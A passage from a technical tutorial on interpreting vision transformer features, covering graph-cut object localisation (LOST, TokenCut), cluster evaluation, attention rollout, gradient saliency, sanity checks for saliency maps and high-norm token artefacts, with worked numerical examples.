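where cut(A, B) is the total weight of the edges between the groups and vol(A) is the sum of the degrees in A. Without the denominators, the cheapest cut often separates a single weakly connected patch from everything else. Searching all possible splits is impractical for hundreds of patches. If y may take any real values instead of just two, however, the problem reduces to the eigenvector equation Ly = λDy. To get more than two regions, a researcher can take several eigenvectors and run k-means on their values.

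Suppose patches A and B show a dog, patches C, D and E show grass, and their features have these cosine similarities:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.77 | −0.42 | −0.87 | −0.98 |
| B | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.26 | −0.34 | −0.64 |
| C | −0.42 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| D | −0.87 | −0.34 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| E | −0.98 | −0.64 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Every pair with a similarity of at least 0.2, including each patch with itself, gets an edge of weight 1, and all other pairs get weight 0. The degrees are then 2, 3, 4, 3 and 3, and the only edge between dog and grass is B–C. Cutting it gives a normalised cut of 1/5 + 1/10 = 0.30. Separating A from the other four patches also cuts just one edge, but gives 1/2 + 1/13 = 0.58, so minimising the normalised cut keeps the dog whole. The second eigenvector, scaled so that A has the value 1, is approximately (1, 0.59,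 −0.19, −0.50, −0.50). Thresholding it at its mean, 0.08, separates A and B from the grass.

### LOST and TokenCut

Two standard procedures use such graphs to draw a box around an object without labels. Siméoni, Puy and colleagues (2021), in *Localizing Objects with Self-Supervised Transformers and no Labels*, introduced LOST, which uses the keys from DINO's last layer and connects two patches if their dot product is zero or more:

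1. Choose the patch with the lowest degree as the seed.
2. Among the patches with the lowest degrees, typically 100 of them, keep those connected to the seed.
3. Mark every patch in the image whose dot products with the kept patches add up to zero or more.
4. Draw a box around the connected area of marked patches that contains the seed.

In the five-patch example, A has the lowest degree and becomes the seed. If step 2 considers the four patches with the lowest degrees, it keeps A and B. Patch C has a positive similarity to B, but its similarities to A and B sum to −0.42 + 0.26 = −0.16, so it stays outside the box. The survey *Unsupervised Object Localization in the Era of Self-Supervised ViTs* (2023) explains that step 2 is included because a single seed tends to miss parts of the object.

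LOST's method of choosing a seed relies on the object being smaller than the background. If a dog covers 40 of 256 patches and the two groups are perfectly separate, dog patches have a degree of 40 and background patches a degree of 216. If the dog covers 180 patches, the background patches have the lowest degree and the seed lands there, a failure that the LOST paper acknowledges. The method also needs negative dot products between object and background. If all the features shared a large offset, every dot product would be positive and every degree the same, so degree could not identify a seed. The results therefore depend on the features used. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) found that adding a register to an already trained model made LOST's intermediate maps more focused on the object.

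Wang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Transformers for Unsupervised Object Discovery using Normalized Cut*, replaced the seed with a cut of the whole graph. Their method, TokenCut, connects each pair of patches with an edge, whose weight is 1 if their cosine similarity is at least 0.2 and 0.00001 otherwise. It computes the second eigenvector and splits the patches at the mean of its values. The side containing the patch with the largest absolute value counts as foreground, because weakly connected patches tend to have larger absolute values. TokenCut then draws the box around the connected area that includes that patch.

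The usual score is CorLoc, the percentage of images in which the predicted box overlaps a labelled object's box with an IoU above 0.5. All three methods below use the Small DINO model with 16-pixel patches:

| Method | VOC 2007 | VOC 2012 | COCO 20k |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS] attention, thresholded | 45.8 | 46.2 | 42.1 |
| LOST | 61.9 | 64.0 | 50.7 |
| TokenCut | 68.8 | 72.1 | 58.8 |

The methods all use the same backbone, so the differences come from how each one uses its features. Wang and colleagues also ran TokenCut with a similarity threshold of 0, which connects the same pairs of patches as LOST, and it still scored 67.4 on VOC 2007. Most of its lead on that dataset therefore comes from cutting the whole graph instead of growing a region from a seed. Both methods return only one object per image, and they fail when objects overlap or are partly hidden.

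As with learned upsamplers, clean outlines may not come from the features. Wang and colleagues refined TokenCut's masks with a bilateral solver, which moves mask edges towards edges in the photograph. This raised the overlap with hand-drawn masks on the ECSSD benchmark from 71.2% to 77.2%. *TokenCut* (2022), a later paper on images and videos, describes a related graph method, DSS, which uses colour similarity as well as transformer features.

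### Matching clusters to labels

Clusters have numbers instead of names, so an evaluator has to match them to the annotated classes before computing mIoU. One-to-one matching pairs each class with a different cluster, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the largest total overlap. Many-to-one matching assigns each cluster to the class it overlaps most, so several clusters can share a class.

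Both the matching rule and the number of clusters can change the score while the features stay the same. Suppose an image has 60 patches of grass at position 0 along a single feature, 20 patches of a dog's body at 3 and 20 of its head at 10. With k = 2, k-means groups the body with the grass, because they are closer together. The grass then scores 60/80 = 0.75 and the dog 20/40 = 0.5. With k = 3, each group gets its own cluster:

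| Clusters | Matching | Grass IoU | Dog IoU | mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | one-to-one | 0.75 | 0.50 | 62.5 |
| 3 | one-to-one | 1.00 | 0.50 | 75.0 |
| 3 | many-to-one | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100.0 |

In the extreme case of one cluster per patch, many-to-one matching gives a perfect score to any features, even random ones. A fair comparison uses the same number of clusters and the same matching rule for every backbone.

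A recent evaluation by Gutiérrez and colleagues shows how large the effect can be. They resized images to 448 × 448 pixels, standardised the features of Small models, reduced them to 50 dimensions with PCA and ran k-means on all the validation images together. They matched clusters one-to-one when there was one per class and many-to-one when there were 300 or 500. The labels served only for matching, and each score is the average of five random starts. These are some of the mIoU percentages:

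| Backbone | VOC, one per class | VOC, 300 | VOC, 500 | COCO-Things, one per class | COCO-Things, 300 | COCO-Things, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iBOT | 5.8 | 27.8 | 33.0 | 9.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 |
| CrIBo | 18.3 | 51.3 | 54.5 | 14.5 | 46.0 | 48.3 |
| DINOv2 | 17.1 | 53.5 | 58.2 | 19.7 | 51.6 | 53.8 |
| ReCoCo | 18.7 | 61.7 | 64.8 | 24.6 | 59.3 | 61.6 |

On VOC, ReCoCo's score more than triples between the first two columns, although its features do not change. The ranking can also change, as CrIBo, another self-supervised model, beats DINOv2 with one cluster per class but falls behind with 300. ReCoCo leads in every column, which is better evidence than a lead at a single setting. Extra training doesn't explain its advantage over iBOT, because 200 more epochs of the original iBOT training changed the VOC scores by at most 0.1 points.

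Gutiérrez and colleagues also show clusterings of single photographs, with k set to the number of annotated labels in each photograph, including background. The choice of photographs favours ReCoCo, as in the PCA comparison.

An average over classes can hide an unstable clustering. To train a detector without labels, the LOST paper uses k-means to group its boxes into as many clusters as there are classes, then uses the cluster numbers as labels. Adding the VOC 2012 images to those from 2007 raised the detector's mean score only from 28.6 to 29.9, but the score for bicycles rose from 0.0 to 38.5 and the score for cows fell from 24.0 to 3.6. The detector also had more training data, but such large changes in opposite directions suggest that k-means had grouped the classes differently.

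Scores based on boundaries also have a weakness, because a map full of boundaries will hit most of the true edges. When Ryo clustered features from the encoder of SAM3, a segmentation model, switching from whole images to 5% crops raised the share of brightness edges found from 16% to 92%. But the share of pixels covered by boundaries also rose, from 4% to 59%, and the share of boundaries near a true edge fell slightly, from 34% to 32%.

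### Checking whether the clusters are real

K-means returns k regions for any input, including noise. If the features are spread evenly along a line, k = 2 cuts the line in the middle and reduces the total squared distance to the cluster centres by 75%, so a large reduction doesn't prove that there are separate groups. Independent noise in each patch gives a speckled map that is easy to recognise. Smooth variation is easier to mistake for real regions, because k-means cuts it into compact bands with clear boundaries. The positional ramps that Pawlowsky and colleagues found in features of microscope images could produce such bands.

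One check is to run k-means from ten random starts and compare all ten results. The adjusted Rand index measures how often two clusterings agree on whether a pair of patches belongs together, corrected for chance. It is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones, and the numbering of the clusters does not affect it. Low agreement means that the boundaries are arbitrary, but high agreement is weaker evidence that they are real, since k-means cuts the evenly spread line in the same place from every start.

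Image crops provide a harder test because they change the features as well as the starting centres. With 14-pixel patches, a researcher can resize a photograph to 280 × 280 pixels and take two full-height crops, each 224 pixels wide, from its left and right edges. The crops are offset by exactly four patches and share 12 columns and 20 rows, or 240 patches. The researcher runs the backbone on each crop, clusters only the shared patches and compares the results. Including the other patches would confuse the test, because their content can move the centres. Boundaries should stay on an object if they follow it, and shift with the crop if they follow position in the frame.

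The researcher can test for gaps between the groups by drawing random vectors from a single Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real features, then clustering them with the same k. If k-means reduces the squared distance about as much for the random vectors as for the real ones, the boundaries may be dividing a continuous cloud.

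## Attention maps, attention rollout and gradient saliency

PCA maps, similarity maps and clusters all describe the patch vectors. Attention maps show how much each patch feeds into a chosen token, and saliency maps estimate how much each part of the image affects a chosen output. A patch of grass can stand out in a PCA map because its vector is distinctive, yet have almost no effect on whether a classifier recognises the dog standing on it.

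Such a map helps explain an output only if it is faithful, meaning that it matches what the output depends on. Researchers rarely know the correct map in advance, so they have developed several indirect tests of faithfulness, which do not always agree.

### Attention from the [CLS] token

The best-known attention maps come from the last layer of DINO. Each map shows the weights that one head gives from the [CLS] token to the patches. Caron and colleagues drew them for a Small model with six heads and 8-pixel patches. Each image had 3,601 tokens, one [CLS] token and 3,600 patches, so each map had 60 × 60 cells. Maps from different heads highlighted different objects or parts, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes.

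To score the maps, they kept the patches with the largest weights until these added up to 60% of the total, then compared the resulting mask with hand-drawn object masks from Pascal VOC 2012. These are the overlaps (IoU) in percent for the Small model:

| Patch size | Random | Trained on labels | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels | 22.0 | 27.3 | 45.9 |
| 8 pixels | 21.8 | 23.7 | 44.7 |

A random mask scores above zero because it overlaps the object by chance. If an object fills a quarter of the image and a mask covers 60% of the patches at random, the expected intersection over union is about 0.15/(0.25 + 0.60 − 0.15), or 21%. The label-supervised model with 8-pixel patches scores only slightly above the random baseline.

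The example masks in the DINO paper come from the best head of each model, and Yu and colleagues also picked the best head when they scored CRATE. Someone with an unlabelled photograph doesn't know which head is best, so the maps they see may be worse than the published ones.

The choice of layer also matters. *Teaching Matters* measured the overlap at every layer, using the same 60% rule. Label-supervised models and CLIP did much worse than self-supervised models in the later layers, but the gap was smaller in the early and middle layers. Averaging the attention of all patch tokens, instead of using the [CLS] token's, gave similar results for most models and greatly improved CLIP's result at the last layer. A network may therefore separate objects from their background even if its last-layer [CLS] map is messy.

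A clean attention map doesn't prove that the [CLS] token uses only the object's pixels, because attention has already mixed the patch tokens 11 times by the last layer of a Small model. In some larger models, much of the attention goes to a few background patches that hold global information.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to correct for this mixing by tracing the attention back to the input patches. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed it for language models, but it works the same way for a ViT:

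1. In each layer l, average the attention matrices of all heads to get one matrix Aₗ.
2. Mix it half and half with the identity matrix: Âₗ = ½Aₗ + ½I.
3. Multiply the matrices of all L layers, with the last layer on the left: R = Â_L ⋯ Â₂Â₁.

The patch entries in the [CLS] row of R form the map. Step 2 accounts for the residual connection. If attention only mixed tokens, a layer would turn the tokens t into t + At = (A + I)t. Each row of A + I sums to two, so halving the matrix makes each row sum to one again.

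Take a network with two tokens and two layers, whose attention matrices are

A₁ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.2, 0.8]]  and  A₂ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.9]].

Mixing each with the identity gives

Â₁ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.1, 0.9]]  and  Â₂ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.05, 0.95]].

The first row of Â₂Â₁ is then

(0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1, 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9) = (0.625, 0.375).

Rollout therefore attributes 62.5% of the first token to its own input and 37.5% to the second token's input, whereas the last layer's attention gives each a weight of 0.5. As *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains, each entry is a sum over paths. The first input reaches the first output directly, with a weight of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and through the second token, with a weight of 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025, for a total of 0.625.

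The result depends heavily on step 2. Without the identity matrix, the first row would be (0.4, 0.6), which reverses the ranking of the two inputs. If nine tenths of each token came through the residual connection instead of half, the row would be (0.913, 0.087). The value of half is a convention, and the true proportion varies between tokens and layers because it depends on the lengths of the token's vector and the vector that attention adds to it.

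Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the attention weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from an output token back to each input. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. In the example, the flow is 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.85 to the first input and 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45 to the second, so the values no longer sum to one. The computation grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens. The example photograph, with 261 tokens, needs about 29,000 times as much computation as a 20-word sentence, which makes the method impractical for most images.

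To test these methods, Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder, ranked the words by how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared this ranking with the one from attention. Over 2,000 sentences, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for last-layer attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. The advantage nearly vanished when they tested DistilBERT, a larger language model, on the sentiment of 100 sentences. With input gradients as the reference, the correlations were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The best evidence for rollout comes from one small text model, so it is weak evidence for how well rollout works on image backbones.

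### What rollout leaves out

Rollout uses the attention weights but ignores the value vectors they multiply, and a patch with a large weight can contribute little if its value vector is short. If a token gives a weight of 0.9 to a patch whose value vector has length 1, and 0.1 to a patch whose value vector has length 20, the contributions have lengths 0.9 and 2, but rollout ranks the first patch higher.

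Attention rollout also ignores the MLPs, which can amplify or erase the information that attention brings in. Because it averages the heads, a head that strongly affects the output counts as much as one that has no effect.

Rollout has no negative values, so a patch that lowers the score for "dog" can look as important as one that raises it. It also doesn't use the model's output, so it gives the same map for every class. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, it can't show which patches support which answer. Abnar and Zuidema themselves urge caution in interpreting the weights because of these simplifications.

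### Gradients and Grad-CAM

Gradient methods start from a single output number S that the model computes from the image x, such as the score for "dog" before the softmax. The simplest saliency map is the gradient ∂S/∂x, which measures how sensitive S is to a small change in each pixel.

A small change can be misleading when the score has levelled off. Suppose S = min(x, 1) for a single input x = 2. The gradient is zero, although setting x to zero would reduce S from 1 to 0. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄, often a black image, to the real input:

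IG(x) = (x − x̄) ∫₀¹ S′(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) dα.

In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so IG = 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the change in the score. For an image, the formula applies to each pixel with that pixel's partial derivative, and the values add up to S(x) − S(x̄).

Other variants are designed to produce cleaner maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps from several noisy copies of the image. Guided Backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero as they pass back through a ReLU, a unit that outputs zero for negative inputs. Most ViTs use a smoother function than ReLU in their MLPs, so this method doesn't apply to them directly.

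Grad-CAM works on a feature map instead of pixels. With Aᵢₖ for channel k at location i and N for the number of locations, it computes one weight per channel and then a weighted sum at each location:

αₖ = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂S/∂Aᵢₖ  and  Mᵢ = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵢₖ).

Suppose one channel has the values (4, 1, 0) at three locations and another has (0, 2, 3), with weights of 1 and −1. The weighted sums are (4, −1, −3). Setting the negative sums to zero gives the map (4, 0, 0), which keeps only the evidence in favour of the class.

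Grad-CAM suits convolutional networks that average the final feature map and apply a linear classifier, because the gradient of a channel is then the same at every position. In a ViT, the gradient can vary from patch to patch. If raising a channel increases the score at half of the patches and decreases it equally at the other half, the channel's average gradient is zero and it contributes nothing to the map, even though it affects the score at every patch.

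Grad-CAM produces a blank map when it is applied to the patch tokens leaving a ViT's last layer and the classifier reads only the [CLS] token. Those patch tokens have no effect on the score, so their gradients are exactly zero. Applying Grad-CAM to the tokens that enter the last layer, or to an earlier layer, avoids this problem.

### Relevance propagation in transformers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing each unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among that unit's inputs. In the simplest version, each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the unit's value. If a unit has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 3, they receive 4 and 6.

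*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines this idea with gradients and a product over layers like that of rollout. For each head h in layer l, the method computes the relevance Rₗₕ of every attention weight and the gradient Gₗₕ of the class score with respect to that weight. It multiplies the two entry by entry, sets negative products to zero, averages over heads and adds the identity:

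Āₗ = I + meanₕ max(0, Gₗₕ ⊙ Rₗₕ).

It then multiplies these matrices across layers and reads the map from the [CLS] row.

The gradients make the map specific to a class, whereas rollout gives every class the same map. Suppose the [CLS] token attends to a dog patch and a cat patch with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and these weights are used as the patches' relevance. If the gradients of the dog score are 1 and −2, multiplying them by the relevance gives 0.6 and −0.8, and only the dog patch, whose product is positive, remains. If the gradients of the cat score are −1 and 2, the products are −0.6 and 0.8, so the cat patch remains instead.

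This makes the relevance method a better default than rollout for a transformer with a classifier. The method's backward pass also goes through the values and MLPs, which rollout ignores. But it still discards evidence against the class, and its rules for dividing relevance could have been chosen differently.

A different solution is to build the explanation into the model. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) does this with HiT, a transformer designed to be interpretable at the level of single patches. HiT helps someone who is about to train a classifier, but it can't explain an existing DINO or CLIP backbone.

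### Choosing an output when there are no classes

Gradient and relevance methods explain a single number, such as a classifier's score for "dog". A self-supervised backbone has no such score, so the user has to choose another number to explain. Attention maps and rollout don't require one, which is partly why they are popular for these models.

The user can train a linear probe on the frozen features and explain its class score. The map describes both the backbone and the probe, so a different probe may give a different map. For CLIP, the similarity between the image and a caption is a natural score to explain. The user can also explain a quantity from another visualisation, such as a patch's score on the first principal component, to see which pixels gave the patch its colour in a PCA map.

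Another candidate is the cosine similarity between two images. If a model represents an image by the average v of its patch vectors fᵢ, the similarity to another image's vector w splits exactly into one term per patch:

cos(v, w) = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ·w / (‖v‖ ‖w‖).

A patch with a negative term lowers the similarity. The split is exact for the patch vectors but not for the pixels. It doesn't apply to the [CLS] token, which isn't an average of the final patch vectors.

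*Visual Explanation via Similar Feature Activation for Metric Learning* (Liao, Akpudo and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for convolutional backbones that compare images without a classifier. The method weights each channel by how similar its values are in the two images, then sums the weighted channels at each location. On photographs of birds, the resulting maps overlapped the bird's bounding box by 55.7% on average, compared with 53.4% for the best earlier method.

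However, a channel with close values in both images can contribute little to their similarity. If one channel has the values 0.6 and 0.4 in the two normalised image vectors and another has 0.1 in both, the second gets the larger weight, although the first adds 24 times as much to the cosine similarity (0.24 compared with 0.01). The benchmark doesn't penalise this because it measures whether the map covers the bird, not whether the model used the bird.

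### Randomising the weights

A map that explains a trained model should change when the model's weights change. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down to the input, and comparing the saliency map at each stage with the original. In a separate version, they randomised only one layer at a time. They ran the tests on a convolutional network trained on ImageNet (Inception v3) and on smaller networks trained on images of digits and clothing.

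The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed substantially as the network's trained weights were replaced with random ones. The maps from Guided Backpropagation, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when no trained weights were left. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

With Integrated Gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after many layers were randomised. The correlation of the absolute values stayed high, but that of the signed values fell to about zero almost immediately. Multiplying the gradient by the input explains much of this. In an image of a digit, the black background has the value zero, so the product is zero there whatever the weights are, and any two maps share the digit's shape.

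The team also trained new networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but their maps from Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients still showed the outlines of the digits, and could have passed for sensible explanations to someone who looked only at the pictures.

Later work showed that failing the test doesn't always mean a method ignores the model. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a digit image contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both respond to it. They designed tasks in which the two should differ. In one, each image combined two small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted only the relevant photograph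 for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for a random one. Guided Backpropagation therefore passed the test on these tasks.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems. One concerns the structural similarity index (SSIM), which researchers often use to compare the maps. For two maps A and B, it contains the factor

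(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C),

where σ_AB is their covariance, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of independent noise have a covariance of zero, so this factor is close to zero if their variances are much larger than C. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore do very well, although it depends on nothing in the model. Gradients in networks with ReLUs resemble noise, which helps them in the test.

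The other problem is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the computation intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no layer above them can, so a faithful map should leave that patch dark both before and after randomisation. In a network with residual connections, much of the signal also bypasses the randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of a ResNet-34, the class scores before and after were clearly correlated. The same argument should apply to ViTs, which also have residual connections.

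The randomisation test is still in use. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applies it to HiT and reports that the rank correlation between the maps before and after randomisation is low, though the Pearson correlation is higher. This result is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, because noise would also pass the test. Liao and colleagues randomised their network from the first layer upwards and found that the maps deteriorated. This is an easy test for their method, because randomising the first layer changes every feature above it, and therefore any weighted sum of those features. Failing the test on a suitable task is a reason to doubt a method, but passing is only weak evidence that the method is faithful.

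### Deleting patches

Deletion tests change the image instead of the model. The tester removes the patches that a map marks as most important, one group at a time, and records how quickly the model's score falls. If the map is faithful, the score should fall faster than when the tester removes the same number of patches at random.

This test and weight randomisation can rank methods very differently. When Binder and colleagues replaced regions with a blurred copy of the image, Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly outperformed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. Guided Backpropagation therefore located regions that affected the output, even though it is the best-known method to fail the randomisation test.

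Deleting regions by greying or blurring them makes the image unlike the training images, and the score may fall for that reason alone. With a ViT, the tester can instead leave the patches' tokens out of the sequence, but the model may not have been trained on incomplete sets of tokens either. Deletion can also miss redundant evidence. If a photograph shows two dogs, removing either one alone may leave the dog score unchanged, which would suggest that neither matters.

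In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) used deletion to check the map of cosine similarity between each patch token and the [CLS] token, which many people would read as a measure of importance. They masked patches in the input images to a Base model trained on ImageNet labels and measured its accuracy again. Masking the most similar patches, up to 70% of the image, did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it by about a point, while masking the least similar patches caused a sharp drop.

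The high values lay mostly in the background. Shi and colleagues explain that information about the object spreads into background tokens, which makes those tokens resemble the [CLS] token. The pixels beneath them contribute little. In this model, the similarity map shows where information about the class ends up, not which pixels it came from. The experiment did not test attention maps, but they have the same problem.

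### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

An important use of saliency maps is to reveal that a model relies on a spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether the maps can do this when the user doesn't know what to look for. They trained convolutional networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they added a tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the images of one class.

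To confirm that a model had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images that the model had assigned to other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the marked class. They called a model spurious if this happened in more than 85% of cases and normal if it happened in less than 10%. They then compared saliency maps using SSIM, on which they regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the results for the tag in hand X-rays:

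| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious model on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model on tagged images, compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Spurious and normal models on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlight the tag when the model uses it, but only somewhat less when the model ignores it, so a bright tag is weak evidence of a shortcut. Every method performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the cue was known.

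The last row simulates a user whose test images happen not to contain the tag. The team concludes that the maps give such a user no clear warning. But for three of the four methods, the two models' maps are only weakly similar. Whether this difference is meaningful depends on how much the maps of two normal models differ.

The team also asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. About half had trained a machine learning model before. For models that relied on spurious cues, the median rating was 4 without any explanation. With SmoothGrad maps it was 3, whether or not the team had warned participants about such cues. Participants clearly rejected these models, with a median of 2, only when they had a warning and used TCAV, a method that measures a model's sensitivity to a concept the user defines in advance.

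Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than people can see. For each of three cues (a small square, a stripe and noise), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models on simple images. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single saliency map which kind of model had produced it, and tested it on maps from models it had not seen. The classifier was right 80% of the time for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise, compared with 50% for guessing.

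The classifier also worked on images without the cue if they belonged to the class that the cue had marked in training, with an accuracy of 84% to 90%. For images of other classes without the cue, its accuracy was only 59% to 69%. But this approach requires many models already known to be spurious or normal, which someone checking a single hospital classifier doesn't have.

The same paper casts doubt on the SSIM scores. Cardozo and colleagues compared heatmaps of pure noise with an ideal map of the cue and got an SSIM of 0.965, close to the perfect score of 1, whereas Adebayo and colleagues had found values near zero for random images. A likely explanation is that the variances were much smaller than the constant C in the formula above, which brings the factor close to one even for unrelated maps. SSIM scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the maps have the same scale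 and the formula uses the same constants.

### A theoretical limit

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for moderately rich classes of models such as neural networks, complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for a baseline. It is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. Integrated Gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over many combinations of the others.

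A user can't tell from a complete attribution alone whether slightly increasing a feature will raise or lower the output. For a single feature, let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and compare the models f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x². Both equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. Yet increasing x slightly from 1 raises f and lowers g.

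The theorem shows that these methods can fail, not that they fail for every network or question. It doesn't cover Grad-CAM or rollout, which don't satisfy completeness, but that isn't evidence that they do better.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely, then evaluating the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to answer it. They find that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. The switching test that Adebayo and colleagues used to label their models works this way. A researcher can check whether a classifier relies on a hospital tag by pasting the tag into X-rays that lack it and counting how often the diagnosis changes. Saliency maps can help researchers decide to test the tag, but they aren't needed to run the test.

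## High-norm patches that distort the maps

In maps from many large vision transformers, a few isolated patches stand out from a plain sky or wall, although nothing in the photograph explains them. They are usually high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens whose vectors are several times as long as the rest. Because they come from the features rather than the plotting, they tend to appear at the same positions in every type of map.

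### How the fault looks in each view

In an attention map from the [CLS] token, high-norm patches appear as bright spots in the background. They take up so much of the brightness range that the object can be too dark to see.

High-norm patches also distort similarity maps. Suppose ordinary patch vectors have a length of 40, and six of the 256 patches in the example photograph also contain an extra vector of length 200, which is the same for all six and perpendicular to everything else. Those six patch vectors then have a length of about 204. If one of two neighbouring sky patches receives the extra vector, their cosine similarity drops from 0.9 to 0.18, so a similarity map seeded elsewhere in the sky has a dark spot at that patch. If the seed is one of the six, the ordinary sky patches all appear dark and the other five high-norm patches appear bright, with similarities of about 0.96, even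 if their ordinary parts are perpendicular.

PCA is also highly sensitive to these patches, because a few extreme ones can dominate a component. One colour channel, probably the first, then mostly separates six patches from the other 250. K-means can likewise put them in a cluster of their own, which appears on the map as scattered single cells with the same label.

The outliers don't show up in every facet. In OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues found distinct spots in maps made from keys and queries but none in maps made from values, because the value matrix filters out the outliers. A value map without spots therefore doesn't show that the layer's output is free of outliers.

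### Plotting the norms

Plotting the length of every patch token helps diagnose this distortion. A histogram over many images shows whether the model has a separate group of long tokens, and a map of the lengths in one image shows whether those tokens coincide with the odd patches.

*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) plots such histograms for 5,000 ImageNet photographs. OpenCLIP Base had two distinct groups of tokens, and its maps had pronounced spots. DeiT-III Small, a label-supervised model, had a single group with a long tail, and its maps looked noisy but had no clear spots. DINOv2 Base had one narrow peak and clean maps.

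The lengths have to come from before the final layer norm. That step gives every token the same length (√768, or about 27.7, for a Base model) before it applies the learned scale and offset, so most of the difference is gone afterwards. The affected tokens still have unusual directions, so the spots can stay visible in PCA and similarity maps even when the histogram looks normal.

Norms from the last layer can also be misleading, because the highest-norm tokens in DINOv2 Large shrink there. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* therefore identifies them at the output of the second-to-last layer. Plotting the norms for several layers is safest.

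No single norm cutoff works for all models. Darcet and colleagues chose 150 for the Giant DINOv2 model by looking at the histogram, while a cutoff of 75 suited OpenCLIP Base in the later work. A percentile cutoff is convenient, but flagging the 2% of tokens with the largest norms will flag some even in a model with no outliers.

### The discovery and the probes

Darcet and colleagues compared the token lengths of the original DINO with those of DINOv2 and found no outliers in DINO. In the Giant DINOv2 model, most patch tokens had a length below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150, or about six patches in the example photograph. The long tokens separated from the others around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after the first third of training. Of six DINOv2 sizes, from Tiny to Giant, only the three largest had them.

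The team also found outliers in Base versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT-III but none in a Large masked autoencoder, so size isn't the only factor. The team suspects the autoencoder has none because its training loss concerns only local patches and doesn't require a summary of the image.

High-norm tokens mostly appear on patches that, at the start of the network, closely resemble their four neighbours, such as patches of sky. They are also more common near the image border, where photographs usually show background. In the released DINOv2 model, they also form vertical stripes. These stripes have been traced to the training code, which shrinks the grid of position embeddings from 16 × 16 to 7 × 7 without smoothing it first.

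To find out what the high-norm tokens contain, the team trained linear probes on them. One probe predicted a token's position in the grid and another reconstructed the pixels of its patch. The team also trained a classifier on one token from each image, picked at random from either the ordinary or the high-norm tokens.

| Probe on the Giant DINOv2 model | Ordinary token | High-norm token | [CLS] token |
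|---|---|---|---|
| Position, accuracy (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Pixel reconstruction, error | 18.38 | 25.23 | – |
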